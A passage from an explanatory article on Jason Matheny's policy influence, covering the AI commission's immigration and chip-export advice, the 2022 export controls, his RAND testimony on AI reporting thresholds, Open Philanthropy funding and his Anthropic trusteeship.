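- As a precedent for the doctoral green cards, it gave a bill that the Senate had passed in 2013, which would have exempted even more graduates from the limits.

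Similar ideas were common in Washington by then. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes that in 2020 a House Armed Services task force had called for measures to attract and keep foreign STEM talent. CSET may have helped make such proposals respectable among security officials, but the Commission could have written this chapter without CSET.

The Commission also proposed ways to bring technical specialists into government, and VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* covered them when the final report came out. A digital service academy would educate civilians who agreed to work for the government afterwards, and a digital corps would give technologists in federal agencies a career path. The workforce group, which Griffiths chaired, handled these proposals, and Matheny was not a member. The academy remains a proposal. In 2021 the government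 started the U.S. Digital Corps, but this was a much smaller scheme, a two-year fellowship for people at the start of their careers.

The immigration advice has done no better. Zwetsloot (2021) saw a bipartisan consensus emerging that STEM immigration was a national security priority, but Congress did not act on it. Neufeld (2025) wrote in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* that the law on permanent residence had barely changed since 1990 and still limited employment-based green cards to 140,000 a year. According to the National Security Policy Center (2026), foreign graduates with AI-related degrees still had three main options in July 2026: enter a lottery for a temporary work visa, wait perhaps a decade or more for a green card, or leave.

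### Matheny, the staff and other sources of advice

Matheny's assignments, first technology transfer and then cooperation with allies, connect him most closely to the export controls. That plan depended on the Dutch and Japanese governments, so it fell partly within his area. It also fell within Darby's, which covered hardware and the protection of technical advantages. Darby has at least as good a claim to the chapter as Matheny, because he is also the first listed author of a May 2020 white paper that was one of the sources for the investment-screening advice in the technology protection blueprint.

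The staff wrote the drafts, so the staff member who had joined from Georgetown could have been a second link between CSET and the Commission. But no record shows that this person came from CSET.

Other think tanks also had good access to the Commission. An appendix to NSCAI's *Interim Report* lists the organisations the Commission had consulted by November 2019. Harvard's Belfer Center published proposals on chips meant to guide the Commission, including investment in advanced manufacturing at home. CNAS had perhaps the best connections, since Work, the vice chair, had been its chief executive and Scharre had helped lead the first meeting of Matheny's group. In December 2019 CNAS published its own plan for American AI policy, which included more research money and easier immigration for skilled workers. Its semiconductor report, *Rewire*, came out in September 2022, too late to influence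 the Commission.

CSET therefore most plausibly influenced the details of the equipment controls, such as which machines to restrict after lithography, where the Commission cited Khan directly. Matheny may have done more in meetings, particularly by persuading colleagues that the controls would work only if allies joined. But the Trump administration had already learned this in 2019, when it had to ask the Dutch government to stop ASML's sale.

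## What did Matheny do in the Biden White House and at RAND?

Matheny served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. During that time, officials planned the first broad controls on chip exports to China, which the government announced after he left. He has led RAND since July 2022. In 2023 he urged Congress to oversee the most powerful AI systems, and he has since faced criticism over RAND's funding and its role in President Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

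### Three titles, one job

CSET announced on 8 March 2021, a week after the Commission approved its final report, that its founding director was joining the administration. Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) listed three titles:

- deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, a senior rank on the White House staff
- coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC)
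- deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science

Matheny's White House work was in practice one job spread over two offices. In a study of Biden's China strategy, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the job as overseeing all technology policy, foreign and domestic. The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, called him the "go-to guy" for explaining to the administration how new technology affected national security.

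Several colleagues went into government too. Tarun Chhabra of CSET became the NSC's senior director for technology. Saif Khan, whose work on chips the Commission had cited, and Ben Buchanan also came from CSET. Matheny hired Buchanan, according to government records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Chris McGuire came from the Commission's staff, where he had been director of research.

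Former officials mostly credit people other than Matheny with the detailed work on chips. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that the group had instructions to start on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, before Matheny's appointment. Several of those officials called Chhabra a key architect of the policy. The Carnegie study credits McGuire and Chhabra, along with the NSC's economics team, with finding the supply chain's chokepoints and the legal means to use them.

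In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan named five members of the small group that had pushed for the controls, including himself but not Matheny. He recalled that Matheny had asked, "How many other things like this are out there?" Matheny wanted to know whether the government could find ten more such opportunities. Buchanan said officials later did something similar with biology equipment, but he knew of nothing else as important as chips. His account suggests that Matheny, as a senior official, supported the work and wanted to extend it, while specialists handled the details.

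### The dates

| When | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 | The Commission approves its final report |
| March 2021 | Matheny joins the White House |
| Summer 2021 | Cabinet-level officials approve the NSC's technology strategy |
| Late 2021 | Officials finish a first plan for chip controls |
| Early 2022 | Biden approves the controls |
| June 2022 | Matheny leaves |
| August 2022 | Biden signs the CHIPS and Science Act; officials tell Nvidia that it needs licences to sell its best AI chips to China |
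| 7 October 2022 | The Commerce Department publishes the controls |
| January 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan agree to follow |

Matheny was in office while the NSC settled its strategy and wrote the first plan, though both policies were published after he left. The date of Biden's approval comes from The Wire China. According to the Carnegie study, doubts at the Treasury and Commerce departments repeatedly delayed the final decision. Biden may therefore have agreed to the controls in principle and left their scope open.

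### The tax credit

The CHIPS and Science Act gave the Commission much of what it had wanted for American industry. The act included $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, $13 billion for research and training, and a 25 percent tax credit, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS*.

If a company spent $10 billion on qualifying buildings and equipment for a factory, the 40 percent credit that the Commission wanted would have been worth $4 billion. The credit in the 2022 act was worth $2.5 billion. In 2025, Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, for property that enters service from 2026. The same factory would now earn a credit of $3.5 billion, $500 million less than under the Commission's proposal. Direct subsidies could make up the difference for companies that received them.

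Buchanan credited Chhabra and Khan with the White House's work on the act. The Wire China's *Kei Koizumi on the U.S.-China AI Competition* calls Koizumi, then OSTP's principal deputy director, a key architect of the act. Matheny worked in the same offices as all three and must have known about the bill, but the tax credit had been before Congress since 2020.

### Controls that went further than the Commission's advice

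The Commission had proposed presumptive denial only for lithography machines, and much lighter rules for AI chips. The October 2022 controls applied presumptive denial to both the chips and advanced chipmaking equipment. For chips, the government also used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that a lead of "a couple of generations", which had been the Commission's goal, was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible.

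Buchanan's account helps explain the change. In 2020 researchers published "scaling laws", which describe how AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. Officials who accepted these laws expected the effect of a restriction to grow, because a country short of chips today would fall further behind with each new generation of models. According to the Carnegie study, the NSC's technology staff argued for moving quickly on these grounds.

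The Commission had also wanted the United States to act jointly with the Netherlands and Japan. The administration had been negotiating with both for months but acted alone in October. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, called this a "down payment" that showed the allies America was willing to bear some of the cost. By the end of January 2023, both governments had agreed to join, but their rules stayed looser than the American ones, including on whether their engineers could service machines in China.

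Buchanan thought in hindsight that the administration could have been tougher by applying the foreign direct product rule to equipment from the start. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that sales of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. So the administration was less strict about the machines than about finished chips, though the Commission had cared most about the machines.

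### Have the controls worked?

The controls are still in force in late 2026, though the government has both tightened and loosened them since 2022. In October 2023 the Biden administration banned sales to China of the A800 and H800, slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the original rules. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. The Trump administration then used the controls as a bargaining tool. In August 2025 it lifted its own ban on sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip, in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. It later decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200, a decision that a guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* called a disaster for national security. Beijing still had not approved imports of the H200 when Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* came out.

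Officials had argued over the likely effects from the beginning. The Treasury expected China to catch up whatever Washington did, and preferred to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which would give American negotiators some leverage. NSC staff replied that China was already trying to replace American technology, so continued sales would only help its military develop AI faster.

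In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez defended the controls by arguing that China still can't make comparable chips, partly because it lacks the equipment. Its companies have to link together larger numbers of weaker chips, which costs more and uses more electricity. Perry World House argues that China will go on subsidising its own chip industry even if the controls are relaxed, because it knows that Washington could cut it off at any time.

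However, Charles Wessner of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told lawmakers in 2026 that Chinese firms had made substantial progress in overcoming the controls on chipmaking equipment, according to S&P Global. Phenomenal World (2025), a publication on political economy, judged that the chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Nvidia's revenue in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, according to The Wire China, although China's share of the company's total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent.

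Estevez and Wessner could both be right, since China can make real progress and still be behind. Many of the policy's best-informed defenders helped design or run it, and Chhabra has since moved to the AI company Anthropic, which lobbies for export controls. There is fairly good evidence that China has fewer and worse chips than it would have without the controls. It is much harder to tell how far this has held back Chinese AI models, because companies can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or use them more efficiently.

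### RAND and the 2023 testimony

RAND's board announced on 7 June 2022 that Matheny would become RAND's sixth president on 5 July, succeeding Michael Rich, who had led it since 2011 (RAND, 2022). RAND runs four research centres for the federal government, three for the Defense Department and one for Homeland Security, so officials in Washington readily listen to its president. In RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), Matheny gave his priorities as making democracies more competitive, preventing technological disaster, and countering "Truth Decay", RAND's term for the declining role of facts in public life. The second priority was close to a subject he had written about in 2007.

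He testified to Congress on AI at least three times in the first half of 2023. In his March testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he told a Senate committee that AI could help people build new cyber weapons and more destructive pathogens. He said governments would struggle to respond because private companies held most of the expertise and harmful uses of AI are hard to tell from harmless ones. One of his eight proposals was to treat high-performance computing hardware as critical infrastructure and consider tracking where it goes.

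In April he told another Senate panel that he was deeply worried about cyber and biological weapons developed with AI, against which there was no reliable defence. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an overview of that testimony, he said the models behind such weapons would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American chips and tools. On this view, export controls help protect against catastrophe as well as keep the United States ahead of China, which was the Commission's case for them. He also co-wrote a RAND report on how to protect model weights, the numbers that store what an AI model has learned and allow anyone who copies them to run it.

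By June the proposals were more exact. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny asked the House science committee to make companies report three things to the government:

- clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips
- training runs that use more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), which was more than any known model had needed at the time
- models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model

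He also wanted cloud companies with federal contracts to check who their customers were before training large models for them. He wanted developers to assess risks before training and test for safety before release. For the longer term, he suggested research on controls built into chips to stop anyone from developing large models without safeguards.

Matheny argued that these measures would be good for business. He said a serious accident could end the United States' lead in AI, much as nuclear accidents had turned people against nuclear power, while a reputation for safety would attract customers. The weakness in this argument is that developers bear the costs of reporting rules and safety tests immediately but cannot see the accidents these prevent. Still, he was now asking for legal duties on private developers, whereas the Commission had proposed no binding limits on the use of AI.

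### The executive order

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it within hours of returning to office in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny to demand records of RAND's part in the order. Cruz cited a *Politico* report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section with the reporting rules. He also noted that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to the Senate in September 2023, the month before Biden signed it. Cruz saw the order as an attempt to control speech and protect established AI companies.

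RAND has acknowledged a smaller part in the order. A spokesperson told Fox News in 2025 that Matheny had "no role" in crafting it, and that researchers had supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*).

Even if this is true, Matheny could have had some influence. Alstott wrote that his own testimony built on Matheny's, and the order set its reporting threshold for most models at 10^26 operations, the number Matheny had given Congress four months earlier. The White House could have taken the number from Matheny's public testimony, from RAND's researchers or from another source. RAND routinely gives officials technical advice, so the dispute is about who was paying for it.

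### Open Philanthropy's money

By Cruz's count, Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. Of this, $10.5 million came in October, the month of the executive order. Matheny could spend that money at his discretion, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Open Philanthropy also gave him discretion over $2.5 million for a training programme and a research fund, and $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which Alstott has directed.

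In *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024), Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by Matheny's work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the original grant to CSET, recommended the $2.5 million gift. The funder was therefore backing Matheny personally as he moved from job to job. This gave him unusual freedom for the head of a research organisation funded largely by contracts, but it also makes it harder for RAND to present the money as support for the institution alone.

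The *Washington Examiner* extended the criticism to Matheny's time in government. He had brought in Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder of CSET, where Buchanan had worked. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, had invested in Anthropic in early 2021. Critics saw a conflict of interest because Anthropic later supported the chip controls that Buchanan worked on.

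The details weaken the charge. The government reimbursed Georgetown for the salary every month, and CSET's researchers had proposed chip controls before Anthropic existed. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The *Examiner* itself noted that donors often choose people who already agree with them. It is harder to answer the broader complaint that a rich donor can make one school of thought much more visible in Washington without giving anyone instructions.

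Matheny had encouraged people who shared his outlook to enter government. In his 2017 talk to effective altruists, he said that even "fairly junior positions" there could carry great influence. Fox News reported that an unnamed former defence official accused him of placing people with a bleak view of AI in government and think tanks since then. RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny wants talented young people to enter public service and values a wide range of views, and that RAND does not approach AI as an "existential threat".

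### A trustee at Anthropic

In September 2023 Anthropic named Matheny as one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees, who serve one-year terms, have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors normally answer to shareholders, and that the company wanted some of them to answer to people who would also weigh the public's interest.

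Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* had given 31 December as the end of his term. Cruz's letter of September 2024 still described him as a trustee, about nine months after he had left.

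In October 2023, however, Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic, an AI developer, while RAND's researchers were advising the White House on rules for such companies. He could not profit from Anthropic's success, but he had a formal duty to its mission, and his reason for leaving the trust suggests he saw how the two positions could conflict.

### RAND's work on AI since 2025

RAND studied military AI before Matheny arrived, and it now also has a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In an essay for the centre, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr argued that the United States and China should rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead of threatening preventive war over AI.

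Other RAND researchers have written about how to get through the transition to advanced AI safely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy for avoiding disaster however the AI race goes, rather than for winning the race or slowing it down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries that cope better with ordinary AI accidents could gain a decisive competitive edge. Matheny made a similar case to Congress in 2023, though the researchers' views are their own.

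Matheny made his most detailed proposals in 2023. In September 2025 his spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny accepted that the Trump administration might see AI differently from its predecessor, and that he wanted RAND to help it shape policy. The spokesperson pointed to RAND's work on subjects in Trump's AI Action Plan, including secure data centres, energy and biosecurity. Matheny was still RAND's president in April 2026, when RAND (2026) announced three new trustees.
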